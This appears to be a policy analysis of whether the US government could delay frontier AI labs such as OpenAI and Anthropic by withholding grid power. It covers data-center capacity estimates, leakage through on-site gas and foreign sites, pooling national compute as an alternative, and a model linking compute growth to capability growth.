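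Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, mostly American, that need 20.4 GW including cooling. It estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing (range 30% to 78%), which implies about 45 GW worldwide. The US share is 75%, or about 34 GW. The true US figure may be somewhat lower, since Data Centre Magazine (2026) counts only about 41 GW of US data centers of all kinds. A reasonable working figure for the United States is 30 GW.

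Estimates of construction differ even more. The property firm JLL counts 66 GW under way in North America, according to Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, while Data Centre Magazine gives 25.3 GW for all the Americas. JLL says 77% of its total is in newer markets such as West Texas, which a survey centered on established markets could miss.

For comparison, the United States has roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity.

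| Capacity | GW | Equivalent share of US generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, operating or under construction | 11 | 0.8% |
| US AI data centers in operation | About 30 | 2.3% |
| Amazon's US data centers in development | 44 | 3.4% |
| All North American data centers under construction, by JLL's count | 66 | 5.1% |
| All US data centers forecast for 2030 | 118 | 9.1% |

The Amazon figure comes from Cleanview's *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers*, and the 2030 forecast from BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

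Blocking 80% of the power that OpenAI and Anthropic add would be difficult because they rent nearly all their computing, usually from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The government therefore couldn't identify the labs' future power just by looking for their names on grid applications. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of computing by October 2026, but only 5.9 to 9.6 GW was tied to specific sites. Its suppliers may be able to place the rest wherever they find power.

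If the government couldn't tell which sites the labs would use, it might have to block 80% of all new AI capacity. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of US data center capacity. If the same share applies to JLL's 66 GW, blocking 80% of the AI portion would mean withholding at least 26 GW, more than the corrected 18.5 GW for Berg and Ho's entire national project. Most of the companies affected would not be the government's rivals.

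The labs could also rent computing that others use now. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they tripled their power by outbidding other tenants in existing data centers, the freeze would start to constrain them after 31 months instead of 18. They probably couldn't get that much, since vacancy is around 1% and other tenants have contracts. But Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1 from a rival lab. To prevent such deals, the government would have to control who rents computers, which its powers over electricity and land don't allow it to do.

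### How much leaks out

On-site generation is the main way labs could get around a state that withheld grid power. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers, while BloombergNEF counts 124 GW and could find a target opening date for only 56% of it. Developers won't build all of this, but the labs need only a small part. About a quarter of the power at Anthropic's known sites, some 2.5 GW, will come from on-site gas.

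Labs can afford to pay a lot to avoid waiting. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than $5 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic reportedly took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $2 billion per gigawatt (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). Even with the added cost of installation and fuel, generators could be worth buying if they save a year.

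The next table shows how much this matters when g is 4 and the government blocks everything except the leak.

| Share of new power that escapes | Months if all power goes to the run | Months if half stays with users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 |
| 10% | 25 | 13 |
| 25% | Never | 18 |
| 40% | Never | Never |

If a quarter of Anthropic's future power also came from its own plants, the government couldn't delay the company's largest training run just by blocking its access to the grid. But Anthropic would have to give up nearly all its other uses of power to keep the run on schedule. If it kept half its power for serving users, the run would fall behind after 18 months.

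Foreign sites add less for now. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both labs have looked for existing sites of 20 to 30 MW in the Nordic countries, and that Anthropic has also looked in the UK. A gigawatt would take 40 sites of 25 MW. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a Norwegian site. If another 10% of a lab's new power came from abroad, bringing the leak to 35%, a lab that kept half its power for users would have about 29 months. The US government could reduce that leak by refusing chip licences.

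The industry has already found ways around local obstacles. Tom's Hardware reports that opponents blocked 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Yet JLL recorded 25 GW of new North American demand in the first half of the year, about twice as much as a year earlier. This suggests that closing some sites mostly moves construction elsewhere, though it is weak evidence about a national freeze because the opponents weren't targeting particular labs.

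### Pooling instead of withholding

Berg and Ho estimate that merging American AI computing would give the largest project four to five times the computing it has now, even without new power. The chips could stay where they are, and each organization could keep the same balance between training and other work.

More recent data support this estimate. Epoch AI gives median figures for five labs at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74, Google DeepMind 1.58, Anthropic 1.19, Meta 1.00 and SpaceXAI 0.62. Together they have 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Including the rest of the country's AI computing would raise the multiple to about seven, although much of the added computing serves advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers.

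When computing quadruples each year, having 3.5 to 5 times as much equals 11 to 14 months of growth. A public project could gain this lead as soon as it was able to use the merged computers together. Withholding power would take much longer to produce the same gap. Suppose the public project and a private lab start level, the project keeps quadrupling its largest run each year, and the lab gets no new power. The lab would keep up for 18 months, and the project's largest run would take another 17 months to become 4.5 times as large as the lab's.

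Pooling would also be difficult, because the labs use a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which engineers can't easily combine in one training run. The government would need the companies' agreement, or a law that compensated them. But pooling would give the government the labs' researchers as well as their computers, while withholding power would leave both with the rivals.

### Whether chips, money or staff would run out first

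The labs can't keep growing at their recent rate for long, whatever the government does. If a 5 GW lab kept quadrupling its computing power every year, it would need 14 GW after one year and 117 GW after three. BloombergNEF forecasts about 117 GW for all US data centers combined in 2030.

Money could limit a lab as early as 2027. Adding the first 9.3 GW would cost over $400 billion, at $45 billion per gigawatt for chips, servers and buildings. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, though its suppliers would pay most of the construction cost upfront. Epoch AI expects the industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It argues that once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to keep quadrupling.

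Chips look less scarce than power in the United States. BloombergNEF calculates that chip sales could support 207 GW of new US data centers between 2023 and 2033, which is 63 GW more than it expects developers to build with the available energy. That comparison covers the whole country, so a particular lab or public project could still run short of chips.

Withholding power would be less effective if limits on money or chips slowed the labs' growth. If a lab's largest run only doubled each year, a freeze would take four and a half years to start constraining it. The public project would have to raise money and buy chips in the same markets, so it might slow down too.

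The public project is more likely than its rivals to be limited by a shortage of staff. In an Uptime Institute survey described by Data Center Frontier, 53% of data center operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, with electrical skills among the largest gaps. Researchers are even harder to hire, because Meta has offered them enormous pay packages that ordinary federal salaries can't match.

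### From delayed computing to delayed capability

A lab can improve its models without more computing if it finds better training methods. But researchers test those methods by running experiments, which also need computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* combines both effects. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model:

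growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research and training computing

The model assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that experiments, which also use compute, determine how fast the algorithms improve. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both sources of progress. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale.

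A lab whose power supply was frozen could increase its computing 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 24% of the previous growth rate, so progress would eventually slow to about a quarter of its former speed. The time horizon doubled every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, and at 24% of that pace each doubling would take about 29 months. Moving all the computing that serves users to research would double research computing once, which is equal to about six months of normal growth.

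This suggests that a freeze would start to hurt a lab well before its largest training run fell behind, because a lab that protects that run by taking computing from experiments also slows the work that would improve its next model.

The slowdown would be milder if algorithms kept improving without more computing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements currently make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If that continued, the lab's effective computing would grow 4.9-fold a year instead of 14-fold, and progress would run at 60% of its former speed. Once the lab had used up its slack, it would lose about five months of progress in each further year of the freeze, compared with nine in the harsher case.

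The evidence for the harsher case is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single relationship between computing and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within each set of results. The gains did flatten somewhat for the largest models, though the researchers don't consider this decisive.

They also assume that a shortage of computing limits research more than a shortage of researchers does. If AI systems could do most of the research themselves and improve rapidly with the computers a lab already has, a freeze on new power might come too late. A lab with 5 GW could keep advancing without any more, and the government would have to take away power the lab already had to stop it.

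The lab could also copy the public project. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea, having used 22.6% of its research computing for final runs, more than twice OpenAI's share. Z.ai, at 12.3%, fits it less well. A public project that kept its methods secret and sold no access to its models would be harder to copy. If the project started behind the labs, it could catch up by learning from them in the same way.
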